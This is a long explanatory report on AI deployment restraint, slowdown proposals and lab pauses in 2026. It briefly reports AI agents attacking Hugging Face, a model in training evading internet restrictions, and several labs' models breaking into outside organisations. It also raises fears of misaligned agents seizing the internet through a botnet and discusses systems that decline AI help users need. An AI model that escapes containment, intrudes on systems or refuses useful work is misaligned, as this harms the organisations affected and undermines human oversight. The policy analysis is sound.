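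A withheld model can also speed up research on its successor. If Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's research 20% faster, a hypothetical figure, 15 weeks of use would have added three weeks of progress, nearly half the median lead at the frontier. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview fell short of its safety policy's threshold for automated AI research. It attributed the model's unusually large gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research.

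When a model can speed up AI development, keeping it from customers while using it for research would reduce misuse but could increase the lab's lead over everyone who might check its work. This problem is likely to grow. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the company's measure of how much a model can speed up AI development. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait before new models work on more capable successors.

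Restricted release also benefits the organizations outside the lab that get access. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large companies, and a small hospital had to wait for them to fix the software it used. This is easier to defend because everyone who uses Firefox or Linux gets the repairs without needing the model. Who should choose the organizations is a harder question, because a government that can approve the users of a powerful model can favor its own country's companies. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic then restored access for a set of American organizations with the US government's approval.

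### How long does a head start last?

Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos Preview before long. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes Anthropic's warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". About five months after Anthropic announced the model, OpenAI said that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems.

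A temporary delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Suppose they fix a fifth of the remaining dangerous software flaws each month and no new ones appear. After two months, 64% of the flaws would remain, and after five months, 33%. A software company can send out a repair in days, so a delay of a few months matters a great deal. It matters less for biological weapons, because developing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes longer than a few months.

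Open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only about four months, are a harder problem than commercial rivals because their developers can't withdraw them. OpenAI, by contrast, took only about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o, a closed model, after the flattering update. When Altman delayed OpenAI's own open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, he wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model the following month.

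Blocking is also weak protection in an open-weight model, since users can retrain it to stop refusing. Once such a model can hack as well as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview will protect almost nobody. The four-month gap is an average across many abilities, though, so the gap in hacking could be longer or shorter. Restraint by a closed lab is therefore best seen as a way to gain months for particular repairs.

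### Slow AI

A lab can also restrain deployment by designing products that generate less output. *Environmental Slow AI* (Utz, 2026) argues for this on environmental grounds. For widely used models, answering users now takes at least as much energy as training did. Utz, of Simon Fraser University, argues that producing as much as possible is a cultural value that companies build into their products, not a technical necessity. When image generators first became widely available, some heavy users made 2,000 to 5,000 images a week.

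| Principle | Common practice | Utz's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | AI suggestions appear in browsers and documents whether or not the user wants them | The product treats not using AI as a real option and helps the user recognise when an ordinary tool would do |
| Sufficiency | Midjourney makes four images per request, and ChatGPT may answer a simple question with several paragraphs | The output fits the task |
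| Selectivity over retention | Services keep conversations and images unless the user deletes them | Services delete them after a session or a few days unless the user saves them |
| Material visibility | Consumer products show no energy or water use for each request | The product shows an estimate when the user makes a request |
| Friction as affordance | One click produces another answer | The product pauses before expensive operations or suggests improving the request first |

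Utz asks people to make a real decision about whether to use AI, but doesn't ask them to use it less. People often make that decision badly. Utz cites a 2025 study by Qiao and colleagues, who found that users sometimes refused AI help that would have benefited them and sometimes accepted help that left them worse off than working alone. A product that advised people well would therefore sometimes recommend using more AI.

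Utz also proposes a "restraint rate" to measure whether a system suggests alternatives when it should. Researchers would collect requests that an ordinary tool handles just as well, such as sums for a calculator:

restraint rate = requests where the system declines, redirects or recommends not using AI / all such requests

If a system did this for 150 of 200 such requests, its rate would be 75%. A system that refused every request would score 100%, so researchers would also have to report how often a system discouraged people from using AI when AI would clearly help. They could measure this with Utz's proposed benchmark, which includes requests of that kind.

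*Environmental Slow AI* reports no user tests of the five principles and offers them as targets for later experiments. The study by Qiao and colleagues provides evidence of a problem but doesn't show whether these designs would fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added friction for safety reasons, but they treat it as a drawback to reduce. Sufficiency looks more promising commercially. According to InfoCity, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2% higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, a test of professional work, while writing 22% fewer output tokens. That suggests shorter output can also be better, but it is a benchmark result from the company selling the model.

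An image service could settle some of this with an inexpensive experiment. It could give half of its users one image per request and the other half four, then compare how many images each group made and how satisfied they were. If people in the first group asked for more than three extra images each time, the smaller default would increase the total.

### Frugal AI

Frugal AI has a similar aim but starts with the organisation that buys or builds a system. *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, tells an organisation to define the task first, ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that is good enough. In mathematical terms, it should choose the model m that minimises R(m), subject to

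Q(m) ≥ q + s

Restraint in deployment can mean choosing the model that uses the fewest resources while meeting the quality the task requires, plus a safety margin. Suppose a clinic needs to sort messages with 95% accuracy and wants a margin of one percentage point, so the model must reach 96%. A small model with 96.5% accuracy costs 0.1 cents per message, and a large one with 98% accuracy costs 2 cents. The clinic should choose the small model, although the large one would rank higher on a leaderboard. If the small model's extra mistakes could hurt patients, the clinic set its requirement too low.

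The framework's practical measures cover data, computing, models and daily operation. They include preparing better data, choosing an efficient architecture, training more efficiently, compressing models, adapting an existing model instead of training a new one, retrieving relevant documents for a model to use, and using suitable chips. An organisation can measure its progress in answers per kilowatt-hour. It would also have to repeat its safety tests on any compressed model.

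Efficiency alone may not reduce the total resources that AI uses. If each task needs half as much energy but people run three times as many tasks, total energy use rises by 50%. Economists call this a rebound effect, and Utz acknowledges that careful design can't prevent it. The Indian framework therefore proposes a cap on total resource consumption. This is the only measure here that would directly limit volume, but a company that earns more when it sells more tokens has little reason to adopt a cap voluntarily. A government could impose a cap on the public services it pays for, where the framework would also make frugality the default.

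Many users will want more output, sometimes for good reasons. A designer may need four images to compare them, and a programmer may want an agent to keep trying all night. Slow AI can accommodate these users if it changes only the defaults, so that anyone who wants more can ask for it. A strict cap can accommodate them only if it leaves room for the work that people value most.

Whether a lab gains from shorter answers depends on how it charges. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however long the answers are, so shorter answers save the lab money. When a business pays by the token, shorter answers save the business money but reduce the lab's revenue, unless other customers are waiting to use the chips. Labs are therefore most likely to shorten answers first in their subscription products, or when they are short of chips.

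## How would a deliberate slowing of development work?

A deliberate slowdown would limit how quickly labs build more capable models, to give safety work time to catch up. Limits on release alone can't do this, because a lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The table lists the main proposals, starting with the least demanding for labs.

| Proposal | What labs would do | When they could go further |
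|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Keep developing, but wait at certain points | When the wait is over and outsiders have checked the safeguards |
| Limits at thresholds | Develop freely up to an agreed level of capability, then halt | When monitoring or another safeguard reaches a milestone |
| Full stop | Stop building more capable models | When researchers can show that the next ones would be safe |

### From the 2023 pause letter to the employees' letter

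In a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace argued that people who feared advanced AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly. She pointed out that societies had held back other tempting technologies, such as human cloning. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No frontier lab announced such a pause.

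Within two months of the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a milder measure, an agreement among the leading developers to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. It also proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the largest projects and restrict them if necessary.

*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, asks for the tools to make a slowdown possible but does not ask for a slowdown. A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, about a quarter of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Google has many times more employees than Anthropic, so a much smaller share of its staff signed.

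### What is the extra time for?

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early. In his September essay, he recalls that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that slowing down to study them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

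Two developments persuaded Amodei that labs should slow down. Progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, interpretability, longer testing and "operational excellence". Operational excellence matters because misconfigured systems contributed to several of the year's escapes and break-ins.

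Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a reply to Amodei's second essay, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI systems did much of the safety research. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

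Extra time also helps only if people use it to work on safety. If a lab delays a model while its researchers keep improving their training methods, it may end up with a more capable model and no better safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to tell how a lab had used the time, so Amodei starts his plan with a way to check.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which labs and governments could take in any order. Each frontier lab would accept embedded evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify them. Meanwhile, Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and do more to prevent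 the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

Embedded evaluators would check whether a lab follows its stated practices. They would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but thezvi says they haven't received all of it. Even a lab with good intentions has trade secrets to protect, and giving outsiders broad access is expensive and annoying.

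Giving evaluators full access might still not be enough. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens huge fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work at Anthropic, while one earning a similar salary would probably depend on the same funders as the lab. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

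An earlier Anthropic proposal addresses part of this problem. As The Decoder describes it, developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient evaluator. Assignment would help even if the lab paid the evaluator, because a strict evaluator wouldn't lose future clients. But it wouldn't stop evaluators from hoping for a job at the lab. A rule could make them wait a year or two before taking one, but that would make evaluators harder to recruit.

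### Amodei's five principles for a law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that legislation should cover five things. Lifland quotes or describes the details of each.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a lab starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or outside organisations they license |
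| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier lab |
| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve future ones |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security |

The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, provided it followed a defined process. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a lab from lawsuits.

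Labs could easily satisfy some of these requirements on paper. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports and values the ones that labs already publish, which often embarrass the labs. But he can't see how to specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He has the same doubt about Anthropic, which wrote a thinner document for California's law than for its own policy. He also worries about mandatory tests, because the major labs already run tests, and requiring them adds little unless a bad result has consequences.

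Giving the government power to block models would add consequences, but officials could misuse that power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the rules to shut out newcomers, because only rich labs could afford to follow them. Lifland accepts that decisions to block models will involve contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still rather leave those decisions to the government than to companies judging their own products.

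Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but puts commercial ambition first, and objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. A rule that requires every lab to do what Anthropic already does costs its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. Karpf wants the state to set the terms, and he cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could already hold AI companies liable much more aggressively for the harm they cause.

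Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf, who was writing about the September one. Amodei now says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he asks for binding law. But thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors could reasonably conclude that Anthropic hadn't bound itself to anything. Anthropic has a stake in the rules, so legislators have good reason to seek advice on the details elsewhere, but a rule that helps Anthropic could also be good for the public.

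### The waiting period

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. In its extreme form, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involved. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to try. He doesn't want to ban all use of AI in AI research, since labs have used models for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently.

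Under Amodei's rule, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic's experiment is a 14-day version of the rule that exempts safety research.

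Suppose a lab takes 120 days to build each generation of model and needs the newest model's help throughout. Without a wait, it builds about three generations a year. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days, which reduces the pace to about two generations a year. A 90-day wait reduces it to about 1.7, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce it only to about 2.7.

The real effect would be smaller, because work on different generations overlaps. Researchers could carry on with the older model during the wait. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days adds this many days to the cycle:

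w(1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait to use it delays staff by only 30 days, because in that time they do with the old model what would take 30 days with the new one. The table gives the number of generations per year for a 120-day cycle.

| Wait | No progress during the wait | New model makes research twice as fast | New model makes research 25% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
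| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

A waiting period therefore slows a lab only slightly while each new model adds little to the speed of research, and slows it more as models become more useful to it. The wait also has a larger effect if automation shortens the rest of the cycle. A lab that could build a generation in 30 days would produce about 12 a year, but only about four if it had to wait 60 days after each one and made no progress in the meantime. Both properties suit a rule aimed at runaway self-improvement.

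A lab could weaken the rule in other ways. It might already be pretraining its next model when the wait begins, and pretraining depends more on chips than on a model's advice. It could also improve its models in many small steps, none "significantly greater" than the last. Some safety research also improves capability, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. An embedded evaluator could check records of which model researchers used, but would find it harder to judge the purpose of their work.

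Lifland's group put the proposals into its forecasting model. The group assumed that the 60- to 90-day rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which it calls generous.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

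In the model, imposing a 60- to 90-day wait on every new AI model until AI research is fully automated delays that automation by only about the length of one wait. Postponing a single pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because researchers keep working while the run waits, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

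Lifland likes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Instead of Amodei's thresholds, he prefers a cap on the computing power labs use for AI research. A cap would apply continuously, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular model was safe enough. But it wouldn't stop research from becoming more efficient with the same chips.

### A limit based on perplexity

If labs agree to halt at a common limit, they need a way to tell when one of them has reached it. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed using perplexity and other measurements. Labs would promise not to cross the limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). His example of a milestone is a successor to the systems that monitor a model's chain of thought. He eventually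 wants a series of limits, each with its own conditions.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the essay in which he made the proposal, gives the company's scores as log-perplexity, or loss.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
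| A later model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New capabilities that OpenAI can't predict |

These scores are much lower than Chinchilla's because OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code, which is more predictable than ordinary text. Exame (2026) stresses that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not a limit proposed by Pachocki, who hasn't given a number.

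Perplexity has some advantages as a limit. A lab can measure a model's perplexity before training it to do anything useful, so a halt could come before the dangerous abilities are fully developed. Perplexity also reflects better methods, not just more chips. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus considers it a much better basis for pacing than computing power. It has remained informative from GPT-2 onwards, while exam-style benchmarks go out of date when models start to get everything right.

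But perplexity doesn't measure the capability a lab adds after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. thezvi observes that OpenAI's base models barely improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI gained by teaching models to reason. A lab that reached the limit could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning and inference.

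Comparing labs is also difficult, partly because they split text into tokens differently. A model that uses shorter tokens has less to predict each time, so its loss per token tends to be lower. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests using bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = loss per token / (average bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose one lab's model has a loss of 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes, and another's has a loss of 0.65 with tokens that average three. The second looks better per token, but the first is better per byte, at 0.29 bits compared with 0.31. The labs would still need to test on the same dataset, because a model trained mostly on code will predict code well. Microsoft made a direct comparison by using OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

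Sharing the test data with every lab would also make it easier for them to manipulate their scores. Labs usually have a reason to inflate their scores, but under a limit they would have a reason to lower them. A lab could leave certain kinds of code out of its training data, score poorly on the agreed test and still build a more capable model. Evaluators would have to keep the test data secret and change it often.

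Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 covers about a fifth of the remaining distance if the floor for OpenAI's data is 0.40, but nearly half if it is 0.60. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger jumps in intelligence, in which case equal reductions in the score wouldn't be equally safe. Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because the test sample is small.

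The milestone is even less well defined than the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A vague milestone would let a lab under pressure declare success early. If the milestone were demanding, a temporary halt could become indefinite, and labs might abandon the agreement, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

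Publishing the scores was useful even if the limit never comes. Competitors learned something about OpenAI's position, and outsiders got evidence that pretraining had sped up in 2026. thezvi wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures, which would show how fast each lab is progressing even if the scores couldn't be compared between labs.

### How much smarter than people?

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a broader statement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. To pass each capability threshold, a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, it would have to show that its models can be monitored,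 since models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Pachocki would lift a limit once monitoring had caught up, but Altman and Brockman say even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to remove every limit. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

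Perplexity is a poor basis for that decision. A score of 0.70 on OpenAI's code doesn't show whether a model is slightly or vastly smarter than a person, even though Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ. To find that out, someone would have to compare models with people on real tasks, and the answer would differ by task.

The statement also leaves enforcement open. Diario TI points out that the statement relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants a law. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A voluntary agreement wouldn't solve that problem unless someone could inspect every lab.

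### The case for a full stop

Advocates of a full stop think pacing leaves too much danger. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Such a ban would put the burden of proof on developers.

Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50 when the driver needs to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He finds the 14-day rule almost too inadequate for words. Even if six more generations of Claude had to follow the start of runaway self-improvement before AI became as dangerous as he fears, which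 he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

Häggström compares AI development to driving in fog near an edge. Slowing down gives researchers time to react only if they can tell roughly how close a dangerous capability is. If they can't, they will still reach it unprepared, just more slowly. OpenAI has admitted that it can't predict what the next drop in perplexity will bring, which supports the comparison to fog. But the comparison leaves out other developers, who might keep going after one has stopped.

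Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to build superintelligence, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down too. The aim throughout is to prevent anyone from building the most dangerous AI until researchers know with high confidence how to do it safely.

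Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes powerful AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country and company took part. If Amodei would, his objection is mainly about rivals, and a treaty that inspectors could verify would answer it.

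Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If it takes only a year or two, American rules might provide most of the necessary time, because the United States has some lead over China that it could give up. Lifland expects the work to take many years, in which case no lead would be long enough and a slowdown would have to include China.

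## Can restraint hold while rivals keep going?

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their work in 2026 while other labs carried on, and neither visibly lost its place at the frontier. But their pauses lasted only weeks or months, and outsiders could check very little about them. A slowdown of a year or more would probably need several labs, and eventually several governments, to hold back together. Coordinating this would raise legal and political problems that a lab pausing alone doesn't face.

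### Four pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

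OpenAI paused again after a model in training reached the live internet on 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company stopped other training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models used tools. OpenAI promised to resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It could hardly have tested and released GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November without resuming some of this work.

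Anthropic's first pause followed the discovery that its models had broken into three organisations. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. On 30 November it announced a second pause, of six weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that this applies to the next model's pretraining, not to all of its research and development. According to WPXI, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

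| Pause | What stopped | What continued | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra | After two weeks, and on 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Sales of released models | At least partly by mid-November |
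| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training and product releases | After several weeks for the training environments |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Other research and product sales | Planned for January 2027 or later |

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog that is very critical of Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin.

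Anthropic's stock market listing provided a partial check. Tech Trenches quotes the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic "recently" delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. If this was the same delay, investors could have read about it five weeks before Amodei's essay made it news. Embedded evaluators could check more thoroughly if Anthropic let them compare its earlier training schedule with later records of its chip use.

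Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to product launches and fundraising. But the leading labs release models so often that a warning on almost any date would fall near some lab's launch.

### What did the pauses cost?

Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead on the Epoch index. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days could also be right, because Anthropic's next model may reach customers six weeks late even if the company's researchers lose very little time.

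OpenAI's August pause had no lasting effect that outsiders could see. Altman has acknowledged that the company's new safety measures have real downsides, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after its largest run could go ahead. In November, Astra's successor was level with Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index. Without the pause, OpenAI might have been well ahead by then, so this is evidence that the company stayed competitive despite pausing, but not that the pause didn't set it back.

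Anthropic had already made a longer sacrifice with Claude Mythos, which it held back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic's staff could use the model during those months, which would have recovered part of the loss.

The prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expected a large loss. The filing also warned of the opposite risk, that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic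 will go beyond embedded evaluators only if the whole industry does. The pretraining delay went somewhat further than that.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November. They closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45. That added about $260 billion to the company's value, far more than a six-week delay could plausibly be worth, so the rise is harder to interpret than it looks.

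Economists usually estimate the effect of news on a share by subtracting the return they would have expected from the wider market that day. This works only if nothing else important happened to the company at the same time, and on 30 November a lot did:

- MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.
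- Amodei's essay also proposed a law that might burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.
- OpenAI published its own call for limits, so investors could hope that a close competitor would slow down too.
- There had been rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic hadn't confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown.

The 7% rise at the opening is slightly more informative than the full day's rise, because index funds tend to buy near the close. But other traders knew the funds would be buying and could have bought early. Even after the jump, the shares were below $111.50, the price at which they began trading 11 days earlier. At most, the rise shows that the day's other news outweighed any harm investors expected from the delay.

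### What did rivals do?

Most of Anthropic's rivals endorsed a slowdown and kept releasing models. By late September, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had joined Altman, Musk and Hassabis in supporting one, though they disagreed on how to do it, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump opposed the idea.

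Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, less than three weeks after Hassabis had welcomed Amodei's first essay. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had followed. On 18 September, Google had disclosed that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

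Meta was less willing to join in. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security. He was defending each company's right to set its own pace. But Meta also disclosed in August that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a misconfigured test.

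These releases don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of the pauses, since Google must have planned Argon long before September. But no other lab is known to have stopped training because OpenAI or Anthropic had. This fits Gan's model, in which rivals respond only partly to one lab's restraint, although pauses this short can't really test it.

Gan's numbers also allow a rough estimate of what a six-week pause could achieve. In the model, a month of safety research adds 0.086 units of knowledge, and S units multiply all later danger by e^(−S). Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so the multiplier is e^(−0.12), or about 0.89. If all three labs paused for six weeks at the start, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%. If only one paused and the others didn't react, it would fall to about 74%. Both estimates are optimistic because they leave out the danger during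 the pause and the extra chips labs would have afterwards.

The timing of the danger could make restraint harder still. Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month race. During those months, each lab would be closest to winning and would have the most to lose by stopping alone.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

While Amodei was calling for slower frontier AI development, his company was speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

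METR had access to test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training computation, staffing and AI use. It also read employee surveys and held about 15 interviews. In its main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

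Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR itself wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI. Most of the benefit came from AI helping human researchers rather than working alone. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

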